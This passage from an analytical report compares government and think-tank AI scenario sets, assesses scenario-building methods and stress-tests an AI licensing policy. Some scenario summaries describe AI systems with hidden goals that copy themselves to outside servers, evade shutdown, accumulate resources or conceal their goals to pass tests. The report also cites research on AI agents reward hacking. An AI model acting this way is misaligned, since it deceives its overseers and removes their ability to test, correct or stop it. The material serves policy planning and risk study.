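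The rules also raised the share of combinations that include automated AI research, from half of the original 512 to 80% of the remaining 210 (168), because two of the four rules remove only futures without it. This share doesn't measure how likely those futures are, but a team that chose at random from the remaining combinations would mostly pick futures with very fast progress. The staff could correct the imbalance when they grouped the combinations, and they did keep a scenario in which progress flattens.

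### Definitions decide what survives

A pairwise check works only if everyone means the same thing by each value. Ritchey considers this a strength of the method, because vague concepts cause trouble as soon as people compare them. The Centre's published rules contain several examples.

In its list of factors, the Centre uses "narrow US lead" to mean that the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its leading Chinese competitor, but in the exclusion rule it uses the term to mean that the United States is at least a year ahead. The rule removes 64 of the 512 combinations under either definition, but the two definitions describe different situations.

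If the lead is less than a year, an American company cannot be the clear front-runner, because a clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of every competitor. The rule then mainly removes futures in which a Chinese developer is far ahead and there is no international agreement. If the lead is at least a year, the rule removes futures in which an American company is far ahead without an agreement. Those futures are coherent, and they are probably what most people imagine when they worry about a single dominant AI company. The factor's name and another example, in which the United States has only a marginal advantage, both fit the shorter lead. The staff may well have used that definition throughout, but someone who applied the rule as written could delete the wrong futures.

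The open-weight rule has a similar problem. The Centre says it excluded futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. Its coding instead removes futures with powerful open-weight models where guardrails equal 0, meaning that they fail to prevent large-scale misuse. These are the futures the Centre wanted to keep. Correcting the coding would still leave 210 combinations, but 70 of them would be different. One ending of the published Plateau scenario features large-scale misuse of an open-weight model, which suggests that the staff applied the rule as worded and made the mistake when they wrote up the method.

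Changing the 0 to a 1 would only partly solve this, because the Centre defines the guardrails factor in terms of closed models and biological design tools. Those guardrails could work perfectly while criminals misused an open-weight model that anyone could download. The list has no separate factor for misuse of open-weight models, so it cannot cleanly represent the future the rule is about.

The alignment rule has the oddest result: it deletes every future in which AI has not automated its own research and alignment remains unsolved. The Centre reasons that alignment is less critical in these slower futures, but that is a good reason to merge the aligned and unaligned cases rather than delete the unaligned one. The world of late 2026 would probably fail this test, so a team relying on the code alone could have excluded the present. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled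 falls short of the Centre's threefold threshold for automated research, and the Government Office for Science wrote in June 2026 that no known method makes models reliably follow their operators' intentions.

The Centre's final scenarios may still be coherent, since the staff and 20 outside experts read the drafts and would have noticed a story that made no sense. The risk is that a coding rule wrongly removed other futures before anyone drafted them and that nobody noticed, because reviewers of a finished story rarely ask which others were removed.

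### Leaving out futures because they are less useful

The Centre dropped the future in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It explains that it wanted to keep the number of scenarios down and thought misuse mattered more for policymakers who want to prepare for problems. It did not consider the dropped future unlikely.

This is a defensible way to use readers' limited attention, but it affects the conclusions they can draw. Suppose a ministry uses the scenarios to test a ban on publishing powerful models. If every future with such models also has large-scale misuse, the ban prevents serious harm every time. The ministry never sees a future in which the ban stops hospitals and small companies from using the models safely, so the ban looks better than it should, however carefully the ministry runs the test.

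The first British set has the same bias on a larger scale. GO-Science deliberately included no largely benign scenario, because it wanted to leave UK policy out of the scenarios and most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action. It also wanted scenarios that would challenge officials. But a set of only troubled futures makes caution seem to have few drawbacks, because it never shows what is lost under a strict rule when the danger fails to appear. In 2026, GO-Science added a scenario called Augmented Growth to balance risks and opportunities.

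Relevance also depends on the reader. A cybersecurity agency may learn little from a future in which open-weight models cause no serious harm, while an economics ministry may need to consider it. Ruling out a future because it is logically contradictory is valid for both, but ruling one out as irrelevant is valid only for readers who share the team's priorities. Labelling the two kinds of exclusion differently lets readers see which ones depend on those priorities.

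### Scoring influences instead of banning pairs

Pairwise checks don't show which factor influences the other, and they cannot express a mild influence. Experts often know something about both the direction and the strength of an influence. In an annex to its 2026 report, the Government Office for Science describes how each uncertainty tends to affect the others. For instance, security measures usually lag behind capability, and competition between countries can lead them to neglect security. Some influences could go either way. Very capable systems might start an arms race or push governments to cooperate.

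Cross-impact balance analysis turns such statements into numbers. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes the method, which dates from 2001. Experts score how strongly each value of one factor promotes or hinders each value of another, usually from −3 to +3. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up, for each factor, the influences of all the other factors on each of its possible values. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the value it assumes has the highest total or ties for it.

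In symbols, let z be the scenario, let zᵢ be its value for factor i, and let Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) be the influence of that value on value l of factor j. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor j and every alternative value l,

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l).

The example below has three factors. Its scores are invented, though most of their directions come from the British annex. Each score measures the push towards the value at the top of its column, and the opposite value gets the same score with its sign reversed.

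| If this is true | Push towards fast progress | Push towards intense rivalry | Push towards strong security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | −1 |
| Gradual progress | – | −1 | +1 |
| Intense rivalry | +2 | – | −2 |
| Mild rivalry | −2 | – | +1 |
| Strong security | +1 | 0 | – |
| Weak security | −1 | −1 | – |

A hopeful scenario might combine fast progress, mild rivalry and strong security. A pairwise check would probably accept it, because no two of these values contradict each other. But fast progress pushes towards intense rivalry by 2, and strong security does not offset that. Mild rivalry therefore scores −2 against +2 for intense rivalry, so the scenario fails. Fast progress also fails, because mild rivalry slows progress more than strong security helps it.

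Only two of the eight combinations pass. In one, fast progress, intense rivalry and weak security sustain one another. In the other, gradual progress goes with mild rivalry and strong security. A scenario that fails could still occur if governments imposed it from outside, perhaps through an agreement that restrains rivalry, but the influences in the table alone would not sustain it. A regulator that used this test as its only filter could therefore discard the future it hopes to bring about.

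The result also depends heavily on contested scores. If the experts decided that fast progress would frighten governments into cooperating, and changed the +2 in the first row to −2, the arms-race scenario would fail and only the gradual one would remain. Fast progress would drop out because rivalry is the only strong force behind it in this small table. A real exercise would include investment, chips and other causes of progress, but any exercise can lose a plausible future by leaving out one of that future's causes.

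Weimer-Jehle's example has five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. Either everyone is indifferent, or two particular people agree and the other three disagree. In both cases Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither influences the other directly. They are connected through the rest of the group, so someone who looked only at the two of them would miss the connection.

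An analyst can also start from an inconsistent scenario, switch each ill-fitting factor to its highest-scoring value, and repeat. In the same example, one scenario becomes consistent after five such steps. From other starting points, the process may loop without ever reaching a consistent scenario. A University of Stuttgart group maintains ScenarioWizard, software that does these calculations, so analysts don't have to do them by hand (ZIRIUS, *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*).

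Getting the scores is harder. Influence runs in both directions, so nine two-valued factors require 288 scores, twice the number of pairwise checks, and each score takes more thought than a yes or no. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, studied Germany's energy transition using 15 factors with three values each, which meant 1,890 scores and more than 14 million combinations. They had one language model play five experts, who argued about each item and then agreed on an answer. The discussions and later stages of the project ran to more than 250,000 words.

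The transcripts let anyone trace a score back to its justification, which is rare in human workshops. But five characters played by one model are not five independent opinions, and they argued partly because they were instructed to be critical and not to agree too quickly. Ross and Ross's method for handling doubtful scores is more useful to an AI governance body. The panel rated its confidence in each score, and the program reran the analysis many times with random changes to the scores, which were larger where confidence was low. A scenario that stays consistent through most of these changes does not depend on one disputed judgment. Ross and Ross also warn that a consistent scenario may still not make a coherent story, so a person has to read it.

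### What a short set loses

Officials cannot test a policy against 210 futures in an afternoon, and they would struggle to remember how the futures differ. That is reason enough to use a short set, but some ways of shortening the list lose more information than others.

Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, a Norwegian defence study that the Centre took as one of its precedents, tries to cover all external threats to Norway. It describes them using four factors: the actor, its goal, its method and its means. Johansen removed the impossible combinations and sorted all the rest into six classes, including strategic attack, coercive diplomacy and terrorism. A planner loses detail within a class but can still see which combinations it contains. By contrast, when British experts voted for five scenarios out of 13, the other eight were not grouped into any class.

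A team that wants only a few complete scenarios can at least check which pairs of values appear in them. If it has ruled out no pairs, six well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of values for up to ten two-valued factors, but five can do this for at most four. The first British set had five scenarios and five factors, so some pairs had to be missing, but the team could have chosen which ones. It might have included a future with open access and good safety instead of a less important pair. Many combinations of three or more values would still be missing, and a policy may fail only when three things go wrong together.

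The easiest safeguard is to publish the discarded combinations with the reason for each exclusion. The Government Office for Science already encourages departments to develop its scenarios for their own sectors. A health department that wanted to run open-weight models on patient data could use the list to find a combination in which those models are widely available and secure, see that nobody had judged it impossible, and develop it into a scenario.

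## Which AI scenarios have public bodies built, and how have they aged?

Officials can now test a plan against several published AI scenarios instead of writing their own from scratch. The table compares the main sets. The Centre for Future Generations is an independent institute, but it wrote its set for policymakers.

| Maker | Date | Horizon | Leading uncertainties | Scenarios | Intended users |
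|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science (first UK set) | Built in 2023, published April 2025 | 2030 | Capability, access, safety, use, global cooperation | 5 | UK departments and specialists in AI policy |
| Government Office for Science (second UK set) | June 2026 | 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | Capability, access, security, adoption, job displacement, global cooperation | 5 | All UK departments |
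| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | February 2026 | 2030 | Pace of progress in capability | 4, plus 8 variants | Governments |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | 2029 or later, depending on the scenario | Whether AI automates AI research, and whether one developer dominates | 5, with 10 endings | Policymakers, especially in Europe |
| Policy Horizons Canada | 2026 | None stated, though some illustrations are set in 2035 | None stated; the themes are daily life, relationships, reliability and work | 4 | Canadian officials who adopt AI or make policy on it |

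### Five British futures

The Government Office for Science sorts its scenarios by how capable AI has become by 2030. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and in Take-Off it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office also scores each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on its six uncertainties. A high score can be bad, as with job displacement, where a 5 means AI mainly replaces workers.

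| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The first two scenarios contain almost the same AI. It writes nearly all code and is a competent assistant on well-defined tasks, while people remain better at setting goals, negotiating and open-ended work. In Slow Burn, the decade ends fairly quietly. Markets fall in 2028 and many start-ups collapse, but the UK avoids a recession. Some hospitals, schools and courts hold back from AI, partly because populist parties campaign against it, and defenders mostly keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, businesses switch to cheap open-weight models, and Chinese systems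 become the standard choice outside the US and Europe. More firms benefit, but so do criminals, who can automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then accumulate resources and evade shutdown.

In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI is more capable. It can do most of what a remote worker does and finish projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mostly expand output instead of cutting staff, unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, two US companies hold nearly the whole market, and from 2029 most firms automate many of the jobs that can be done remotely. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Weaker consumer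 spending cancels almost all the growth AI would have brought, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

These pairs are probably the most useful feature of the set, because they show the same technology leading to very different labour markets and security problems. But they don't isolate the cause of those differences. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also differ in who controls AI and how far countries cooperate, so a finance ministry couldn't tell how much of the unemployment comes from market concentration.

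Take-Off is the most extreme of the five. AI has sped up its own development, and from 2029 it outperforms experts at almost everything. A partnership between the US government and the leading US companies controls the best systems. Allies get limited access months later, and China is close behind. The leading system acquired goals during training that its developers don't know about. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the people in charge dismiss such concerns because they fear losing the race. The economy grows as fast as it did after the Second World War, while unemployment rises above recession levels. People still sign off on major decisions, usually without fully understanding them.

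### The OECD's nine abilities

Hobbs and colleagues treat economics and politics as background and describe the AI itself in more detail. They score it on nine abilities from the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, where 5 is roughly human level. The OECD had rated the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on all nine, and in the Progress Stalls scenario those scores don't change.

| Ability in 2030 | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
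|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Monitoring its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Longest software task | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |

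The last row, extrapolated from METR's tests, gives the longest software task that AI completes at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. A "day" here is 24 hours of work, so the 24-day task in Progress Continues would take an expert 576 hours, or more than 14 ordinary working weeks.

People's work also differs by scenario. If progress stalls, they still write detailed instructions, supply context and check the results. If it slows, they can hand over well-defined tasks that take hours or days, but must review important decisions. In Progress Continues, they set a direction and some limits, and AI does the rest of a digital project. In Progress Accelerates, AI can pursue a broad strategic goal and revise it when circumstances change.

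Hobbs and colleagues pair each path with an older technology. Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips doubled in power roughly every two years for five decades, and from 2000 to 2020 the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate. These comparisons show that technologies have followed each path before, but not which path AI will follow.

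In the main scenarios, the different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. The eight variants relax that assumption:

- **Progress Stalls:** AI becomes a better problem solver in narrow fields such as mathematics, or it becomes a simple agent that monitors its own work but is no more creative.
- **Progress Slows:** Robots learn to cope with clutter and changing light, or AI handles text conversations well but struggles in a group of people.
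- **Progress Continues:** AI forgets what it learns after training, or remains confined to digital work.
- **Progress Accelerates:** AI reaches human level in physical tasks too, or goes beyond human level in most abilities.

A variant can matter more to a regulator than the scenario it belongs to. In the variant with forgetful AI, an inspector could test a system before release and expect it to behave in much the same way a year later. In the main version of Progress Continues, AI learns on the job to some extent, so a single test before release would be less informative.

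### Companies, states and daily life

The Centre for Future Generations gives politics a larger role, because its second variable is whether one developer dominates. In its Big AI scenario, a few American companies sell capable agents that still need supervision, and in early 2027 the US restricts open-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The scenario then has two possible endings. In one, Europe requires publicly funded models to be open, and a European company called NimbusAI becomes competitive. In the other, the US restriction also binds cloud providers abroad, European regulators retaliate, and American companies begin to suspend services that European businesses depend on.

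The Diplomacy scenario has two possible endings in 2032. In one, a global licensing system makes AI safer but favours the few companies with licences. In the other, a pause on development becomes unstable as trust between governments erodes. The remaining scenarios cover a plateau, an arms race and a take-off.

Policy Horizons Canada builds its four scenarios around daily life, with little attention to the pace of AI progress. In the first, AI is everywhere, and a school dashboard shows a mother that her son is fidgeting 6.3% less than usual. In the second, people rely on AI agents for advice and affection, and a newly married woman tells her wife that she has been with an AI for three years. In the third, AI systems are unreliable and people struggle to get mistakes corrected. An insurer refunds a customer $8,634.74 after using a discriminatory algorithm, and a park warns visitors not to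 trust AI advice about bears. In the fourth, AI changes most jobs without fully automating them, and a faulty software update shuts down more than a million robots.

These vignettes would be of little use to an agency deciding how to inspect the most capable models, but they would help a privacy commissioner or consumer ombudsman more than the OECD's scores would.

### Subjects the sets leave thin

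All of these put the pace of technical progress first, except the Canadian set and the International Monetary Fund's two 2026 scenarios. The IMF scenarios concern adoption instead.

The Government Office for Science lists several weaknesses that follow from its scenarios' focus on technology and politics. Loneliness, inequality, education and the quality of jobs appear only where they affect adoption or job losses. Energy, data and computing power may limit AI use in more futures than the scenarios show. Public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it leads governments to intervene, but the scenarios exclude UK government action.

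The office also concedes that it generally assumes more capable AI will be more widely used. In its scores, no scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score below 4. A department therefore can't use the set to examine a future in which AI is highly capable but hospitals and small firms barely use it because of cost, law or habit. The office accepts that this could happen, and it would matter a great deal to a ministry counting on AI to raise tax revenue.

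Hobbs and colleagues leave a different gap. They discuss regulation, investment, energy and public opinion mainly as things that could speed up or slow down AI, and say little about AI's own effects, such as who would lose work or which companies would gain power. An employment ministry would have to add most of that itself.

### How Britain revised its scenarios

When GO-Science published its first set of scenarios, the evidence behind them was already well over a year old. It warned that parts of the set might soon become dated, and a second set replaced it 14 months later. An annex to the second set explains the main changes.

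| First set | Second set | Main changes that the office explains |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1; access rises |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
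| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Its safety theme moves to Take-Off |
| None | Augmented Growth | A new scenario to balance risks and opportunities |

The most revealing change is the fall in Open Frontier's capability score, which happened because officials had come to expect faster progress, not because they imagined weaker AI in that future. A score of 1 in the second set still means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026, but what officials once called moderate progress now counts as a slowdown. The same score therefore means different things in the two sets, and comparing them directly would mislead a department.

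The Government Office for Science renamed AI Disappoints after a similar change of mind. In the first version, investors lost interest in AI and looked for the next big development. The office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because companies could still find new uses for existing systems even if the underlying models improved slowly.

Take-Off changed in substance because the office merged two overlapping scenarios from the first set, the only two with the highest capability score. Unpredictable Advanced AI had open access and scored 1 for safety. Knife's Edge had tightly controlled access and scored 4, although one system may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. The office kept the low safety score, so the second set has no future in which the most capable AI is also fairly safe. A department therefore can't use the second set to ask which problems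 would remain in that case.

The list of uncertainties lasted better than the stories. After nearly three years the office kept all five uncertainties with only small adjustments, even though chatbots had developed into agents that carry out long tasks, a Chinese company had trained a competitive model at a fraction of the usual cost, and the US had shifted its priority from safety to growth. A department that kept its own list could probably update its scenarios with less work than one that had to start again.

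### Checking the slow futures against 2026

Rapid progress can contradict a slow-progress scenario years before the scenario's end date, while a fast-progress scenario may stay possible almost until that date. The OECD's "Progress Stalls" and the UK's "Slow Burn" are therefore the scenarios to check first.

The Progress Stalls scenario, as Hobbs and colleagues wrote it, is already out of date. In the scenario, AI still manages software tasks of only about four hours in mid-2030, but the Government Office for Science reports that METR's figure had already reached 12 hours by February 2026. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and published the paper on 3 February 2026. The work also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

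The four-hour figure comes from doubling the best result of 2025, which Hobbs and colleagues give as 137 minutes in one place and 217 in another. The 217 may be a mistake for 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes. Doubling 217 minutes would still give only about seven hours. Progress Slows also looks doubtful on this measure, because two more doublings from 12 hours would reach the level it assigns to 2030.

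Software is one of AI's strongest areas, so this result alone would not rule out a stall in others. In Progress Stalls, AI also struggles with novel and changing problems. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When it appeared in March, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The gap shows how much the surrounding software can affect scores, but even 70.3% is far above what any model scored in March.

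AI's performance in mathematics changed more. Hobbs and colleagues reported that AI solved 2% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

AI also settled several famous open problems:

- **Unit distances:** In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.
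- **The Jacobian conjecture:** By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that this conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.
- **The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture:** In November an AI system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved this conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that experts had understood the proof and that software had checked it.
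- **The Riemann hypothesis:** A proof made with AI followed in the same month.

These results also exceed part of what Slow Burn projects for 2030. At the lowest capability score, the Government Office for Science describes AI that can support scientific discoveries in 2030 but can't drive breakthroughs on its own. In mathematics, AI had passed that point within six months of the report's publication. Only the office's two middle scenarios list mathematics among the subjects in which AI far outperforms experts, and the AI of late 2026 already looks closer to those scenarios. Mathematics is unusual, however, because people or software can check an answer with certainty. The proofs don't show that AI can choose a good research question in biology or judge a negotiation, so Slow Burn may still be right that skilled people remain better at open-ended work.

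The central event in Slow Burn, a slowdown in progress after 2028, is also untested. The scenario's 2028 market correction, low adoption by 2030 and limited job losses are untested too. The scenario allows for AI speeding up AI research, as long as it doesn't fully automate it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks at one company, and outsiders can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate doesn't contradict the Slow Burn scenario, but it makes a slowdown harder to explain. For Slow Burn to come true, something such as a shortage of computing power would have to reverse the trend within a few years.

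The estimate also does not establish that the world is in the Progress Accelerates scenario, because a company could double its pace once and then hold it there. The scenario assumes a pace that keeps rising, with each doubling of task length taking 10% less time than the one before. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. If each doubling came 30% faster, the scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3% it would arrive in 2034.

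On one measure, even the second British set of scenarios projects slower progress than its own evidence suggests. The Government Office for Science reports that METR's measure rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months, but its annex gives a doubling time of about seven months. Even at that slower rate, AI would reach tasks of 160 hours, a working month, in spring 2028, yet the two scenarios in which progress merely "continues" describe tasks of a month or longer in 2030. The office warns against extrapolating from this one benchmark, which covers structured work, but its middle scenarios still look cautious on this measure.

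The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, which drew on evidence up to April 2025, is easier to check because it has dates. In it, the largest public models of mid-2026 use well over 10²⁷ operations in training, but progress still flattens by the end of that year as data and investment run short. The Centre was right that AI would keep cheating at its tasks, which Sumer Vaid documented in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026). The rest has not happened, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to AI (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*).

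The Centre for Future Generations also erred on computing power. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations, less than a tenth of the Centre's figure. Kaplan attributed most recent progress to better algorithms. The Centre had included algorithms in its trend estimate, which put the effective gain from algorithms and computing power together at 12- to 15-fold a year. But in the Plateau scenario, AI stops improving once extra scale stops helping. A policy based on that scenario might restrict computing power and miss much of what drives progress.

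The Canadian scenarios have hardly aged, but mainly because they state no time horizon and describe no rate of progress that events could contradict.

AI progress could still stall. Hobbs and colleagues noted that AI could advance rapidly through 2027 and then plateau. A regulator that wants to keep the Progress Stalls scenario can keep its causes, such as technical limits or a collapse in investment, and raise the plateau to the level of late 2026. That would change the test considerably, because AI in the original scenario needs detailed instructions for a few hours' work, while in the updated one anyone who can pay for it has an AI that can prove new theorems.

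## How does a governance body use a finished set?

Officials mainly use a finished set to stress-test policies they are considering. The Government Office for Science also suggests using its scenarios to rehearse sudden shocks and look for early warnings. A simple stress test has four steps:

1. State the policy's aim precisely enough to tell whether the policy has failed, and list the assumptions it depends on.
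2. Place the policy in each scenario and follow it year by year, because a rule that works in 2028 may fail in 2029.
3. Record where it works, where it fails and what would have to change.
4. Sort the measures into robust options, which perform acceptably in every scenario, measures to prepare for particular scenarios, and measures to drop.

Officials may spend most of the session on the scenario they already expect. A workshop guide from CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, avoids this by splitting participants into four groups of mixed backgrounds and giving each group one scenario. But no group can tell which measures are robust until somebody compares all the results.

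### A licence in five futures

Suppose the British government wants to require a licence for any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No company could offer such a model in the UK until government testers had examined it, and licence holders would have to report serious incidents. The aim is that no model capable of aiding a severe attack, or of escaping its operators' control, reaches British users untested. The policy depends on at least five assumptions:

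- Dangerous models take more computing power to train than other models.
- The regulator can find out how much a developer used.
- Developers want British customers enough to comply.
- Models do little harm before their release.
- Testers can recognise a dangerous model when they examine it.

The assumption about computing power is likely to weaken with time. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold.

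In Slow Burn, the licence is easy to run but achieves little. Few developers apply because most now build products from existing models. Much of the remaining harm comes from uses the licence barely covers, such as synthetic media that undermines trust in elections. After the market crash of 2028, it is also unclear who answers for a licensed model if its developer goes bankrupt, a question the drafters may not have considered. In the years to 2040, the office expects developers to search for designs that depend less on scale. If one of them succeeds, the breakthrough could come from a model below the threshold.

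The licence fails in Open Frontier. A shortage of computing power pushes businesses towards cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and a company can download one without asking anybody. Developers who comply bear a cost that their competitors avoid, so the licence could drive customers towards untested models. The government would need rules for the companies that host and use models, and better defences against attacks.

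Augmented Growth suits the licence best. Britain's allies have agreed on safety standards, so the regulator can accept another country's test results instead of repeating the work. The regulator still can't easily confirm that other countries comply, which weakens the assumption that it can learn how a developer trained a model. Since the shared standards already keep most systems safe, a British licence may not add much.

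In Transformation Economy, the regulator deals with only two large American companies and can get to know their systems well. But by 2029 so many British firms rely on those systems that ministers could hardly withdraw a licence without shutting down part of the economy. Fines, or limits on new uses, would be more credible penalties. The licence also makes it harder for a third company to enter the market. It does nothing about unemployment, the worst problem in this scenario, but ministers never meant it to protect jobs.

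The last two assumptions fail in Take-Off. American companies and the US government use the most dangerous systems for months before allies get even limited access, so a test before British release comes too late. The leading system also conceals its goals, so it might pass the test. Britain would need an agreement on access to unreleased systems well before 2029, while it still had something to offer in return.

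Having seen these problems, officials can break the proposal into parts, add the changes that came up, and rate each measure separately.

| Measure | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff who can test models independently | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful | Some use | Robust |
| Incident reports from developers and large users, whatever the model's size | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful | Some use | Robust |
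| Licence triggered by computing power or by dangerous test results | Some use | Little use | Useful | Some use | Little use | Prepare for particular scenarios |
| Backup suppliers for essential services | Little use | Useful | Little use | Useful | Useful | Prepare for particular scenarios |
| Recognition of allies' test results | Little use | Little use | Useful | Little use | Little use | Prepare for particular scenarios |
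| Licence triggered by computing power alone | Little use | Fails | Useful | Some use | Fails | Drop |

The licence with two triggers does at least as well in every scenario as the one triggered by computing power alone, so officials can drop the narrower licence without deciding which scenario is most likely. Choosing between the broader licence and backup suppliers is harder because each does better in different scenarios, and counting the "useful" entries would treat all five scenarios as equally important.

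Another team might rate some of these entries differently, and it should record why. The set also lacks a scenario with both wide access and safe systems, so officials can't test the licence in the future where it would probably do the most damage, by burdening small developers whose models are harmless.

### The missing British government

Officials can run such tests because the scenarios leave out UK government action. If a scenario already included a licence, officials would have to remove it and all its effects before they could compare the world with and without one.

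However, the omission makes the baseline unrealistic. In Transformation Economy, half of the displaced workers find no new job and the British government takes no new action, whereas a real government would respond. A retraining scheme will therefore look better against this baseline than it would alongside the emergency measures that ministers would probably have taken anyway.

Britain has limited influence over the pace of AI research or relations between the US and China, so assuming that it does not act distorts those parts of the scenarios only slightly. But it can do a good deal about adoption and job losses at home, through employment law, taxes and government purchasing, so the British figures for jobs and adoption are the least reliable guide to what would happen in practice.

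Departments may also test policies that work against each other. One might test subsidies for automation in Transformation Economy while another tests a tax on it, each assuming the other does nothing. Departments could address this by running every test twice, first with no other British action and then with a short, agreed list of what the government would probably do. Officials also have to allow for the policy's effect on the scenario itself. For example, if the licence drives customers to open-weight models, Slow Burn begins to resemble Open Frontier.

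In backcasting, participants choose a future and reason back to what would have to happen first. To have Augmented Growth's shared standards in place by 2030, allies might need to agree on tests in 2029, which would require working government laboratories in 2028 and money for them in 2027. RAND's *The use of AI for improving energy security* included a backcasting exercise with people from policymaking and research organisations. The method produces a route to or away from one future, so officials still have to stress-test that route against the others.

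### From possible worlds to government capabilities

A stress test needs a policy that somebody has already proposed. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) start instead with a crisis and ask what a government would have to be able to do about it. Defence and emergency planners have long worked this way. For example, officials can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented servers, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would have to shut the servers down. They can do this without estimating how likely the event is.

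Mengesha and colleagues complain that the British scenarios explore possible worlds without concentrating on actions or capabilities, though they accept that this exploration may be a necessary first step. The description is fair, but the office meant departments to supply the actions. Mengesha and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint about Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which requires an estimate of likelihood and leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or that assessors expect less than once in 100,000 years. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not prepare for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

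The researchers built a library of crisis scenarios in four classes. For each class, they chose three factors with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations, and searched published sources for a scenario that fit each combination. When several fit, they chose the most severe.

| Class of crisis | Factors that vary |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | How concentrated access to the AI is; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has repeatedly improved itself |
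| Concentration of power | Whether somebody intends the outcome; whether the actor has authority to use AI this way; whether a human approves the decisive action |
| AI and biology | Intent; authority; concentration of access |
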